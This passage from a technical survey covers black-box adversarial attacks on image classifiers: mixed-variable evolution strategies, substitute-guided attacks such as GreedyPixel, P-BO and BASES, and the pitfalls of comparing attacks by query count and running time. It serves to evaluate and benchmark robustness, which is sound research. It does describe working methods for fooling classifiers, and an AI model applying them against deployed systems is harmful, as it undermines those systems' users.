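Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack avoid continuous variables, and consensus-based optimisation treats positions as continuous. *CatCMA with Margin* (Hamano, Nomura et al., 2025) presents a general evolution strategy that handles continuous, integer and categorical variables together. The strategy draws candidates from a probability distribution and gradually shifts that distribution towards the better ones.

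The distribution has two parts. A multivariate bell curve covers the continuous and integer variables, and the program rounds the integer ones to the nearest permitted value. For each categorical variable, the program stores a probability for every option. In each round, it does the following:

1. Draw a group of candidates from both parts.
2. Query all of them and rank them by loss.
3. Move the centre of the bell curve towards the better half, and adjust its width and shape.
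4. Raise the probabilities of the options that occur in the better half.

A distribution of this kind can settle too early. If the bell curve becomes narrow compared with the gap between whole numbers, every candidate gets the same integer. If an option's probability falls close to zero, the search will hardly ever try it again. The "margin" in the name is a minimum probability that keeps alternatives available. With $N_{in}$ integer and $N_{ca}$ categorical variables, each of these variables keeps at least a

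$$1 - 0.73^{1/(N_{in} + N_{ca})}$$

chance of taking a value other than its current favourite.

For the 43 categorical variables of the 85-variable attack, this is about 0.7% per variable. Once the search has settled, 73% of candidates would have the most probable option for every variable, and the other 27% would test at least one alternative. Hamano and colleagues chose the figure so that the better half of a group will usually contain only candidates with the best discrete choices, if the search has already found them. The remaining queries can then refine the continuous variables. Sparse-RS has no continuous variables, so it changes at least one pixel with every query.

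The algorithm draws the categories and the continuous values independently. Like TPE, it can learn that column 9 is a good position and that +0.5 is a good amount, but not that each column needs a different amount. In the 85-variable attack, it would therefore have to converge on one column before it could tune the amount properly.

The paper's final comparison tested the method on four synthetic functions against rivals including CASMOPOLITAN, SMAC and TPE. Hamano and colleagues report that their method outperformed these rivals, but they limited CASMOPOLITAN to 400 evaluations because it took a long time to run. One of the functions includes dependencies between categorical variables and the other two kinds of variable. None of the functions is an image attack, and none of the attack papers above tests the method, so its performance on image classifiers is an open question.

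## What does a substitute classifier add?

Sparse-RS, CASMOPOLITAN and most of the other searches described so far start with no information about the target classifier. An attacker with a substitute classifier can learn something before the first query, because an adversarial image built to fool one classifier often transfers, meaning that it also fools another trained on the same task. According to Suya and colleagues, transfer depends on how similar the two classifiers' decision boundaries are, and on whether the attack finds weaknesses that aren't specific to the substitute. Targeted attacks transfer much less often. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, cite a transfer attack that fools some classifiers up to 87.9% of the time when any wrong label counts as success, but at most about 20% of the time when the attacker chooses the label.

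Suppose the attacker of the four-pixel classifier has a substitute whose cat-dog margin has slopes of −2, 1, −2 and −1. The target's slopes are −1, 2, −3 and 1, so the substitute gives the right direction for the first three pixels and the wrong one for the fourth. Moving every pixel in the substitute's directions lowers the target's margin to $0.40 - 5\epsilon$, while the best directions would lower it to $0.40 - 7\epsilon$. The attack transfers without any search when $\epsilon = 0.1$ but fails when $\epsilon = 0.07$, although an attacker who then queries the target with the fourth pixel reversed will succeed.

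### GreedyPixel: which pixel to try next

GreedyPixel, the attack of Wang and colleagues, uses a substitute only to put the pixels in order. It computes the gradient of the substitute's margin at the original image, adds up the absolute slopes for red, green and blue at each pixel, and sorts the pixels from the largest total to the smallest. This takes no queries. The attack then works down the list:

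1. Take the next pixel and build eight images, one for each way of moving its three colour values by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
2. Query the target classifier with all eight.
3. Keep the best version if it has a lower loss than the current image, and otherwise leave the pixel alone.
4. Stop when the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. After the last pixel, return to the top of the list.

At eight queries per pixel, one pass takes 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10 and about 401,000 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. The main experiments allowed 20,000 queries, enough for 2,500 pixels, or 5% of an ImageNet image. The table gives the results with a limit of 4/255. The query averages appear to count each failed attack as using its full query budget.

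| Target classifier | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 100% | 1,997 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 84.7% | 6,662 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.0% | 13,152 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 37.8% | 16,096 | 65.0 |

With 400,000 queries, the success rate on ResNet-50 rises to 99.9%. The attack is fast for its number of queries because it sends them in batches of eight.

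Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel mainly with attacks that also use substitutes or trained generators, the best of which succeeded 42.2% of the time on ResNet-50. They left out Square Attack, which uses no substitute and changes many pixels with each query, while GreedyPixel spends eight queries on a single pixel. The results therefore don't show whether GreedyPixel needs fewer queries than a good search without a substitute. However, its changes are hard to see. In one study, 30 viewers judged 47 of 50 GreedyPixel examples from CIFAR-10 indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 8 of 50 for a generator-based attack at the same limit.

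The substitute adds little. Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with a random order and with an order based on the target's own gradient, which a black-box attacker can't have. Every version succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images.

| Order of the pixels | CIFAR-10: mean queries | ImageNet (ResNet-50): success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,220 | 54.9% | 14,149 |
| Best substitute | 1,997 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
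| Target's own gradient | 1,510 | 86.1% | 7,826 |

The best substitute achieves about a third of the possible saving in queries on CIFAR-10, and about a sixth of the possible gain in success rate on ImageNet. A random order is a reasonable baseline because it visits each pixel once. An attacker who instead picked pixels at random with repeats allowed would need about 7,700 picks on average to reach all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image.

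Ranking by gradient works better for small changes than for large ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that a gradient's prediction for a complete change to one pixel can be wrong by up to $\lambda C/2$, where $C$ is the number of colour channels and $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient changes at that pixel. If each channel moves by only $\epsilon$, the predicted effect shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, but the possible error shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. At 4/255, this makes the error up to 64 times smaller relative to the prediction. Even the target's own gradient can be wrong about complete changes. On two robust ImageNet classifiers, it predicted that changing each of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08, but these changes raised it by 0.02 to 0.05 on average.

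GreedyPixel can also run without a limit on the size of each change, which makes it comparable to a sparse attack. On ResNet-50, this version succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average of 980 queries, while BruSLeAttack succeeded on 98.0% with an average of 913. These results don't show which is the better sparse attack, because GreedyPixel could try changing more pixels than BruSLeAttack was allowed to change. On ResNet-50, 980 queries were enough for GreedyPixel to try about 120 pixels, while BruSLeAttack was limited to 50. On CIFAR-10, GreedyPixel tried about 40 and BruSLeAttack was limited to 10.

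Wang and colleagues also state that after one full pass, changing any single pixel can't lower the loss further. This isn't always true, because later changes can alter which value is best for an earlier pixel, as in the two-pixel example of Moon and colleagues. The claim does hold after a pass that changes no pixels.

### Prior-guided Bayesian optimisation: what to expect before querying

An ordinary Gaussian process predicts an average loss for any candidate far from past queries. Cheng and colleagues replace this uninformative guess with the substitute's loss. Their method, Prior-guided Bayesian Optimisation (P-BO), assumes that the target's loss $F$ is roughly a multiple $\lambda$ of the substitute's loss $F'$. With $\mathbf{y}'$ for the substitute's losses at the past queries and the other symbols as before, the prediction becomes

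$$\mu(z) = \lambda F'(z) + \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \lambda \mathbf{y}').$$

The Gaussian process now models only the difference between the two classifiers. Its formula for the uncertainty stays the same.

In the earlier example, the attacker had queried P and Q, with rescaled losses of −1 and +1, and a candidate unlike both had a predicted loss of 0. Suppose the substitute gives −0.8 for P, +0.8 for Q and −1.5 for the candidate. With $\lambda = 1$, the candidate's predicted loss falls to −1.5, lower than either observed loss, so the attacker has a good reason to try it.

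A poor substitute can make the search worse than having none. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret, the total shortfall from the best possible loss, that is proportional to the norm $\|F - \lambda F'\|$. This norm measures the size and roughness of whatever the Gaussian process still has to learn. Without a substitute it is $\|F\|$. If $F$ and $F'$ are both linear with slopes of total length 1, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, then

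$$\|F - \lambda F'\|^2 \propto 1 - 2\lambda c + \lambda^2.$$

At full weight ($\lambda = 1$), the substitute helps only if $c$ is above one half. Two random directions among 3,072 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and with $c$ that small, full weight makes the norm 40% larger than with no substitute. With $c = 0.4$, full weight still increases the norm by 10%, but a weight of 0.4 reduces it by 8%. The best weight in this example is $c$ itself, which never gives a larger norm than a weight of zero.

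The attacker doesn't know $c$, so P-BO estimates the weight from past queries by minimising

$$(\mathbf{y} - \lambda \mathbf{y}')^\top K^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \lambda \mathbf{y}').$$

For a fixed kernel, this is the same as choosing the weight that makes the observed losses most probable. The program refits the weight before every query. The estimate can be rough with few queries, so the guarantee for the best weight doesn't apply to the fitted one.

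The table compares success rates and mean query counts for untargeted attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries. The means cover only successful attacks. The substitutes were a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 for ImageNet, where the search ran at reduced resolution.

| Target classifier | No substitute | Weight fixed at 1 | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.6% / 83 | 99.9% / 16 | 100% / 15 |
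| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 99.7% / 93 | 99.7% / 25 | 100% / 19 |
| CIFAR-10, SENet-18 | 99.7% / 81 | 99.9% / 14 | 100% / 14 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 94.1% / 104 | 85.4% / 182 | 94.4% / 81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | 98.2% / 102 | 86.8% / 193 | 98.8% / 94 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 86.7% / 170 | 67.5% / 236 | 88.2% / 148 |

On CIFAR-10, both weights save many queries. On ImageNet, full weight makes the attack much worse, while the fitted weight improves it modestly, adding 3 to 15 successes per 1,000 images and saving 8 to 23 queries. After five rounds, the fitted weights were about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, which suggests that the ImageNet classifiers resemble each other less.

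Every CIFAR-10 attack starts with ten random queries, which are included in the counts. The median attack took 11 queries, so at least half of the attacks succeeded by the first query that used the substitute. This is close to plain transfer, and an attacker who tried the substitute's best example first might have avoided most of the ten random queries.

Transfer alone is much weaker on ImageNet. When Cheng and colleagues ignored the target's outputs and kept submitting candidates that the substitute rated highly, they succeeded on 39.8% of images with Inception v3 and 25.6% with ViT-B/16. Successful attacks took a median of only two and six queries, respectively. Feedback from the target is needed for the hard images, since the substitute's candidates quickly fool the target on the easy ones.

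Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, use substitutes in decision-based attacks. Their method searches for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance, measuring the distance in each direction by binary search. It combines gradients from substitutes with random directions to estimate how to change direction so that this distance shrinks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it needed fewer queries than 11 earlier methods.

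### BASES: searching over weights instead of pixels

The BASES attack of Cai and colleagues makes the search space very small. It has $N$ substitutes and gives each a weight $w_n$, with the weights adding up to 1. An inner level builds a perturbation against all of them at once:

$$\delta(w) = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n L_n(x + \delta),$$

where $L_n$ is the attack loss on substitute $n$ and $\delta$ stays within the perturbation limit. The attacker can solve this approximately by following gradients, without any queries. The outer level looks for the weights that minimise the target's loss, $L(x + \delta(w))$.

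The attack starts with equal weights and queries the target with the resulting image. If this fails, it picks one substitute and makes two images, one with that substitute's weight raised slightly and one with it lowered, rescaling the weights each time so that they sum to 1. It queries the target with both images, keeps the better one and moves on to the next substitute. With 20 substitutes, the attack searches over 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values.

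Cai and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times GreedyPixel's. They allowed BASES at most 50 queries per image and the other methods up to 500. TREMBA searches the inputs of a generator trained on substitutes, and GFCS follows the substitutes' gradients. The table gives success rates and mean query counts.

| Method | Size of search space | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
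|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2% / 92 | 90.5% / 70 | 85.1% / 100 |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1% / 101 | 95.2% / 76 | 92.9% / 86 |
| BASES | 20 | 95.9% / 3.0 | 99.4% / 1.8 | 99.7% / 1.8 |

In untargeted attacks, BASES averaged 1.2 queries on all three classifiers. Roughly 80% of the attacks must therefore have succeeded at the first query, before the search had changed any weights, so most of these successes came from ordinary transfer from a large ensemble. The search matters more for targeted attacks. On VGG-19, 54% of these succeeded at the first query and 96% within 50.

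BASES also depends on having many substitutes. Cai and colleagues describe attacks with only four substitutes as challenging, although the success rate still rose quickly as the search adjusted the weights. Using the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights gave results similar to those from the simple up-or-down queries, so a better search over the weights would probably add little.

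### None of the three is a mixed problem

GreedyPixel's search is purely discrete, since each pixel either keeps its original colour or takes one of eight new ones. The P-BO attacks search over continuous changes to the image, and BASES searches over continuous weights. The patch attack of Wei and colleagues solves a mixed problem, because it searches for the patch's position together with the weights of several substitutes and a step size.

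P-BO could be extended to mixed problems fairly easily. The substitute can score any candidate image, whatever discrete choices produced it, so an attacker could add its loss to a Gaussian process with a mixed kernel such as CASMOPOLITAN's. In the 85-variable attack, even before the first query, this would provide some information about all 588 cells, which 250 queries alone can't provide. The attacker would have to run the substitute on every candidate the acquisition search considers. How well this would work is an open question.

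### When the substitute differs from the target

The three methods differ in how much they need from substitutes. GreedyPixel needs one substitute and, in its basic form, one gradient per image. P-BO evaluates its substitute throughout the search, and BASES needs a varied collection. In these experiments, the substitutes had learned the same classes as the target, usually from the same dataset. Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker who downloads a classifier trained on such data benefits from the data even without seeing it. They found little research on attackers who have plenty of data that only partly matches the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most realistic case.

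The substitutes in BASES were particularly similar to its targets. All 20 substitutes and the targets came from Torchvision, a public library. The ensemble included VGG-13 and VGG-16 for the attack on VGG-19, two other DenseNets for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues generated a series of images by attacking VGG-19, then tried them in turn on six classifiers that returned only labels. The targeted attacks had a success rate of nearly 100% on five of the classifiers, but only 63% on ViT-L-16, a vision transformer whose design differs from most of the ensemble.

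A substitute can also differ from the target because its developers trained it to resist attacks. When P-BO used such a substitute against ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, it needed 66 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 15 using an ordinary substitute. It needed 83 without any substitute, so the fitted weight did limit the harm from the mismatch.

Two other studies of robust substitutes reach different but compatible results, because they make different comparisons. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared robust substitutes with ordinary ones across 32 pairs of ImageNet classifiers, with perturbations limited to 16/255, and found that adversarial examples from the robust ones transferred better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with each other and found no clear relation between robustness and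 transfer. It ranked 68 classifiers but tested only one from each tenth of the ranking. With about ten points, even a correlation of 0.5, the upper end of its range, could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues say that robust substitutes also work better for GreedyPixel, but their experiments don't test this because they used random orders as a stand-in for ordinary substitutes.

Such choices can distort comparisons between attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that a high transfer rate can come from the choice of substitute, and warns that the common practice of testing with a single undefended ResNet-50 can overestimate transferability. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating transfer attacks, which can bias the results.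 *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that testers use more than two substitutes, including at least one whose internal representations closely resemble the target's and at least one whose don't.

### The cost that query counts leave out

An attack with a substitute usually needs fewer queries than one without, so comparing the two reveals little about the search method. Suya and colleagues demonstrated this with ODS-RGF, which uses substitutes to choose directions for estimating gradients. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF had shown that it beat Square Attack, which had no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four substitutes in the simplest way, by trying transferred examples first and running Square Attack only on the images where these failed.

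| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four substitutes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The main comparisons for GreedyPixel, P-BO and BASES leave out this baseline. For example, Cheng and colleagues report a mean of 206 queries for Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and 15 for P-BO, but only P-BO had a substitute. A fairer comparison is with P-RGF, which also uses a substitute to estimate gradients and took 55 queries.

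The attacker also has to obtain a substitute. Dozens of trained ImageNet classifiers can be downloaded for free, but there may be none similar to a target trained on private medical images. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that training substitutes to resemble a target takes a lot of computing. Using substitutes also takes time. BASES took about 18 seconds to build one image against 20 of them.

If the attacker has to copy the target by querying it, the copying can use more queries than the substitute later saves. Suya and colleagues cite a method that uses at least four million queries on CIFAR-10 classifiers. P-BO saved 68 queries per image on ResNet-50. At that rate, the attacker would have to attack nearly 59,000 images to save four million queries, and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images.

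## How should queries and computing time be compared across methods?

Most comparisons of attacks count queries and ignore the attacker's own computing time, but an attack that makes few queries may take much longer than one that makes thousands. The query counts can also mislead because papers average them in different ways.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Papers usually report the success rate and the mean or median number of queries, and how they treat failed attacks can determine which method looks better.

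Suppose two attacks try the same 100 images with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. Attack A fools the classifier on 60 easy images after 100 queries each and fails on the other 40. Attack B does the same on those 60 and also succeeds on 30 harder images after 600 queries each.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Mean queries, successful attacks only | 100 | 267 |
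| Mean queries, each failure counted as 1,000 | 460 | 340 |
| Median queries, all attacks | 100 | 100 |

B is at least as good as A on every image, yet its mean over successful attacks is more than twice as high. B's mean includes the hard images that A fails on, which are excluded from A's mean.

Counting a failure as the full budget ranks the two attacks correctly. But it understates the number of queries the failed attacks would have needed, which is more than 1,000 if they could succeed at all. The mean also depends on the budget. If the experimenter allowed 10,000 queries and A still failed on the same 40 images, its mean would rise from 460 to 4,060. The median over all attacks doesn't depend on the budget as long as more than half of them succeed, but it leaves out the harder half of the images and so doesn't distinguish A from B.

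A curve gives more information than any of these numbers. Let $S(q)$ be the share of all attacks that have succeeded within $q$ queries. The height of the curve at any budget is the success rate for that budget, and the median is the point where the curve reaches 50%. The mean with failures counted as the budget $B$ is the area above the curve:

$$\sum_{q=0}^{B-1} \big(1 - S(q)\big).$$

For attack A, all images remain unsolved for the first 100 queries and 40% remain unsolved for the other 900, which gives 100 + 0.4 × 900 = 460.

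Curves for different attacks often cross. *Superpixel Attack* compares its method, which switches the perturbation between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ in patches of similar colour, with four others at two budgets. The table gives the results for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with $\epsilon = 4/255$.

| Attack | After 100 iterations | After 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 50.1% | 80.8% |
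| Square Attack | 47.6% | 84.6% |
| Superpixel Attack | 47.5% | 87.3% |
| Accelerated SignHunter | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Parsimonious | 33.9% | 72.0% |

SignHunter, which flips the signs of large blocks and then smaller ones, led at 100 iterations and was third at 1,000. On the paper's other 18 classifiers, Superpixel Attack led at both budgets.

Unusually, these percentages are out of all images, and the errors include images that the classifier already got wrong before the attack. If a classifier starts with 75% accuracy and mislabels half of all images after an attack, the attack succeeded on only a third of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

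Averaging over classifiers can also hide which attack does better on most of them. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos) studies label-only attacks that keep shrinking the perturbation until the query budget runs out. A useful plot for these attacks shows median perturbation size against number of queries. The paper reduces each curve to one number by multiplying queries by perturbation size and adding up the products, so lower is better. On three of four CIFAR-100 classifiers, HopSkipJump, an older attack, scored about 5,500 to 6,300, while CGBA scored 24,000 to 27,000. On the fourth, a vision transformer, HopSkipJump scored 127,000 and CGBA 52,000, which was enough to give CGBA the better average.

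### Seven optimisers and a misleading column

In August 2026, Zarzecki and Arabas published a test of seven general-purpose optimisers on untargeted attacks against a small CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet ResNet-18. The optimisers were a classical evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution (DE, JADE, SADE and SHADE), the Grey Wolf Optimizer, and INFO, which moves candidates using weighted averages of other candidates. Each kept a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 generations with its default settings, so an attack could make about 250,000 queries.

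The paper describes one column of its results as the number of queries until the first success, averaged over successful runs only, but the numbers are probably generations. Many entries are exactly 1.0 with a standard deviation of zero. If that meant one query, the first random candidate would have fooled the classifier in every successful run, and whenever it failed, the quarter of a million candidates after it would all have failed too.

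The table below gives the CIFAR-10 results for a limit of 0.1 and a small penalty on perturbation size ($\alpha = 0.1$). The last column recalculates the mean, counting each failure as 500 generations.

| Optimiser | Success rate | Mean generations, successes only | Mean generations, failures counted as 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm | 61.0% | 11.2 | 202 |
| DE | 59.7% | 14.9 | 210 |
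| JADE | 50.6% | 8.9 | 251 |
| SHADE | 40.3% | 6.3 | 301 |
| SADE | 37.7% | 11.8 | 316 |
| Grey Wolf | 32.5% | 16.4 | 343 |
| INFO | 26.0% | 1.1 | 370 |

INFO has by far the lowest mean query count over successful attacks, but it ranks last when failures are included. Zarzecki and Arabas call it query-efficient but limited in its success rate, though it seems to have succeeded mostly on images where random noise also succeeds. Nearly all its successes came in the first generation, and their average perturbation per pixel value was 0.056, close to the 0.058 of uniform random noise within the limit. Grey Wolf never succeeded with a limit of 0.01, yet its mean over successes is listed as 0.0, which would be the best score.

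The size limit mattered more than the choice of optimiser. With a limit of 0.2, the evolutionary algorithm's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 97.4% and SHADE's to 89.6%, while INFO reached 53.2%. On ImageNet, five of the seven optimisers succeeded on every image at that limit. Zarzecki and Arabas prefer the evolutionary algorithm and SHADE because they combined high success rates with small perturbations.

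The success rates evidently rest on small samples of 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images, since every CIFAR-10 rate is a multiple of 1/77 and every ImageNet rate a multiple of 1/20. Without the size penalty, no CIFAR-10 attack by any optimiser succeeded after the first generation. This is odd, because hundreds of generations spent lowering the true class's probability should have fooled at least a few more images. A fault in the program or an early stopping rule seems likelier than a real effect of the penalty.

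Large populations use many queries. On ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the evolutionary algorithm took 4.5 generations per success, or roughly 2,250 queries. Square Attack averaged 73 queries with a limit of 0.05, though on a different classifier.

### What has to match

Two query counts are comparable only if the attacks faced the same problem. At least the following should match:

- the target classifier, including its training and the way it resizes images
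- the images and, in targeted attacks, the target classes
- the norm and size of the perturbation limit
- the attacker's access, meaning full scores, a few scores or only a label, and any substitute classifier
- the starting point of the search
- the goal, targeted or untargeted

The number of queries an attack needs depends partly on its starting point. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of images with its first query, before receiving any feedback. Many label-only attacks start from an image of another class and move it towards the original. They have a misclassified image from the start, so the useful count is the number of queries they need to reach a given perturbation size.

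Experimenters also need to check the final image in the same way. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a label-only attack called Latent-HSJA in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. The images it produces lie on the decision boundary, and many returned to the original class when saved as ordinary 8-bit images. ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack rose from 37.9% with 360 queries to 45.2% with 7,200, so the attack was less effective with twenty times as many queries.

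Even a well-matched comparison reveals little if the task is so easy that almost every attack succeeds, because the success rates can't differ much. Suya and colleagues found gaps of about 30 percentage points between attacks on a classifier trained to resist them. They recommend including such classifiers, targeted attacks and small perturbation limits in comparisons.

### When does a surrogate model save time?

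The total time for an attack is the number of queries multiplied by the time each one takes:

$$t = q\,(c + c_f),$$

where $c$ is the overhead per query and $c_f$ is the time the classifier takes to answer. Suppose a method with a surrogate model makes $q_s$ queries with an overhead of $c_s$ each, while a rival such as random search makes $q_r$ queries with almost no overhead. The surrogate method is faster if

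$$q_s(c_s + c_f) < q_r c_f.$$

Subtracting $q_s c_f$ from both sides and dividing by $q_r - q_s$, which must be positive, gives

$$c_f > \frac{q_s c_s}{q_r - q_s}.$$

Dividing the total overhead by the number of queries saved gives the overhead per saved query. The surrogate model saves time only if the classifier takes longer than this to answer a query.

If MVRSM's 45 minutes per image on the 85-variable attack cover a single attack, its overhead is roughly 10.8 seconds per query, or 2,700 seconds over 250 queries. A rival that needs 2,500 queries makes 2,250 more, so MVRSM is faster only if the classifier takes more than 1.2 seconds per query. The table shows how this threshold depends on the rival.

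| Queries the rival needs | Classifier time above which the surrogate method is faster |
|---|---|
| 500 | 10.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| 2,500 | 1.2 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.28 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.03 seconds |

A tester with a modern GPU will rarely own an image classifier that slow. Duwe and colleagues timed one attack at 30,000 queries in 25 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, or about 0.8 milliseconds per query, including the attack's own overhead. At that speed, a rival attack could make more than three million queries in 2,700 seconds.

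But $c_f$ includes every delay before the answer arrives. If a system accepts only one query every ten seconds, $c_f$ is at least ten seconds, and the surrogate method is much faster than a method that needs 2,500 queries.

Queries may also cost money. At the 2018 price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted (2,400 dollars per million), avoiding 2,250 queries saves 5.40 dollars. The surrogate model adds 2,700 seconds (45 minutes) of overhead, so it is worth running if the computer costs less than 7.20 dollars an hour, even when the classifier answers instantly.

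The derivation assumes that both methods succeed equally often. If they don't, an attacker with limited time should compare how many images each method fools within the limit, which means plotting success against time as well as against queries.

### Overhead that grows during the attack

The cubic growth of an exact Gaussian process comes from the kernel matrix, which is $n \times n$ after $n$ queries and which the program has to factorise. If it does this after every query, the total grows with the fourth power of the number of queries, because

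$$1^3 + 2^3 + \cdots + n^3 \approx \frac{n^4}{4}.$$

Suppose a fit takes one second after 250 queries and the cubic term dominates.

| Queries | Time for the last fit | Time for all fits |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 second | About 1 minute |
| 500 | 8 seconds | About 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 64 seconds | About 4.4 hours |

The average overhead per query rises from 0.25 seconds in the shortest attack to 16 seconds in the longest. A surrogate model that saves time in an attack of 250 queries may therefore make an attack of 1,000 queries slower.

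Implementations can slow this growth. If the kernel's length scales stay the same, adding one query to an existing factorisation takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, so a program can do a full refit only every tenth or fiftieth query. In short attacks, searching for the best acquisition value may take longer than the fit, which makes the cubic term hard to see in the total running time.

Overhead can also grow with the number of variables. The evolution strategy CMA-ES normally stores a covariance matrix, which records how every pair of variables varies together. For a full-size ImageNet image, this matrix would have about 23 billion entries. Duwe and colleagues treat the variables as independent and keep only the diagonal, which has one number per variable.

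Other methods need less computing time per query as they run. Superpixel Attack divides the image into finer patches only after it has tried all the current ones, so it computes new patches about four times in 1,000 queries. On a server with an RTX A6000 GPU, computing the patches took less time than running the classifier, and only a very small share of the total time in long attacks.

### What happens when time replaces queries

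Suya and colleagues tested how the ranking of attacks depends on the measure, using 100 ImageNet images and a server with an older GTX 1080 Ti GPU. They compared a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation with RayS, a simple search with little overhead. The Bayesian attack succeeded on more images at low query budgets, but RayS did far better when they measured the attacker's running time instead.

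With full scores, Square Attack fooled more images than the Bayesian attack for the same number of queries and for the same running time. This is important evidence against the case for Bayesian optimisation at low budgets, since the 2019 tests of Bayes-Attack didn't include Square Attack. However, the comparison covers only continuous perturbations and one classifier. Ru, Cobb and colleagues had reported better results with their program, but when Suya and colleagues tried it, it ran extremely slowly and its attacks failed. Suya and colleagues got no reply when they asked how to reproduce the results, so how that method ranks is still unknown.

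The same problem affects transfer attacks, which repeatedly follow the gradients of substitute classifiers. Experimenters usually give each attack the same number of iterations, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five images. MIDI-FGSM had performed slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of iterations, but its iterations took about half as long, and it performed better when both had equal time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, and that longer run still took less time than 40 iterations of a third attack, Admix-FGSM.

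Longer runs don't always help. Against one robust classifier, success peaked after about ten iterations and then declined, even though the loss on the substitute models kept improving. An attacker who can't query the target could not detect this peak.

### Batches

A GPU can classify many images at once in little more time than it needs for one. Suppose it takes 10 milliseconds for one image and 12 for a batch of 20. An attack that needs each answer before it can choose the next query takes 10 seconds for 1,000 queries. An attack that sends 20 candidates at a time takes 0.6 seconds for the same number, and only 1.8 seconds for 3,000. If the provider charges per image, though, 3,000 queries cost three times as much as 1,000.

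A sequential attack can also use batches if the tester attacks many images in parallel and puts one query from each attack in every batch. This shortens the whole experiment but not any single attack, so the tester should state which of the two times is being reported.

DACES, a 2026 attack by Duwe and colleagues, is a label-only version of CMA-ES with a population of 23. They compared its running time with that of three other attacks on an H100 GPU, using 200 images per classifier and 30,000 queries per attack.

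| Attack | ImageNet, seconds | CIFAR-100, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| DACES | 25.0 | 23.6 |
| CGBA | 75.2 | 23.8 |
| Triangle Attack | 126.0 | 107.6 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 300.5 | 169.2 |

All four methods made the same number of queries, but the slowest took 12 times as long as the fastest on ImageNet. Duwe and colleagues attribute the long running time of the (1+1) version of CMA-ES to the fact that it creates only one new candidate at a time. DACES's large lead over CGBA disappears on CIFAR-100.

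DACES varies how many candidates it queries per generation. At first it queries only the one closest to the original image. As the population nears the decision boundary, it queries about six, and finally all 23. This lets it run for 80% more generations on the same budget, but it loses most of the benefit of batching in the early stages.

Hardware can affect computing time more than the algorithm does. The available program for HopSkipJump ran only on a CPU, where it took 4,743 seconds against ResNet-50. DACES took 4,332 seconds on the same CPU, so HopSkipJump was 9.5% slower. On a GPU, DACES took 25 seconds, and comparing this with HopSkipJump's CPU time would make HopSkipJump look about 190 times slower.

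### Equal budgets, unequal work

Timings published by Chen and colleagues in November 2026 show how much the work per query can vary. Their attack uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The attack converts the original image into a noisy version, then alters the image slightly between denoising steps, using the target's scores to choose the changes. The table gives the time per image with ResNet-50 on two NVIDIA GPUs, excluding model loading. DiffAttack and ACA use ResNet-50 as a substitute and never query a target.

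| Attack | Maximum queries | L40, seconds | RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 360 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 720 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD with prompt search | 665 | 22.4 | 13.9 |
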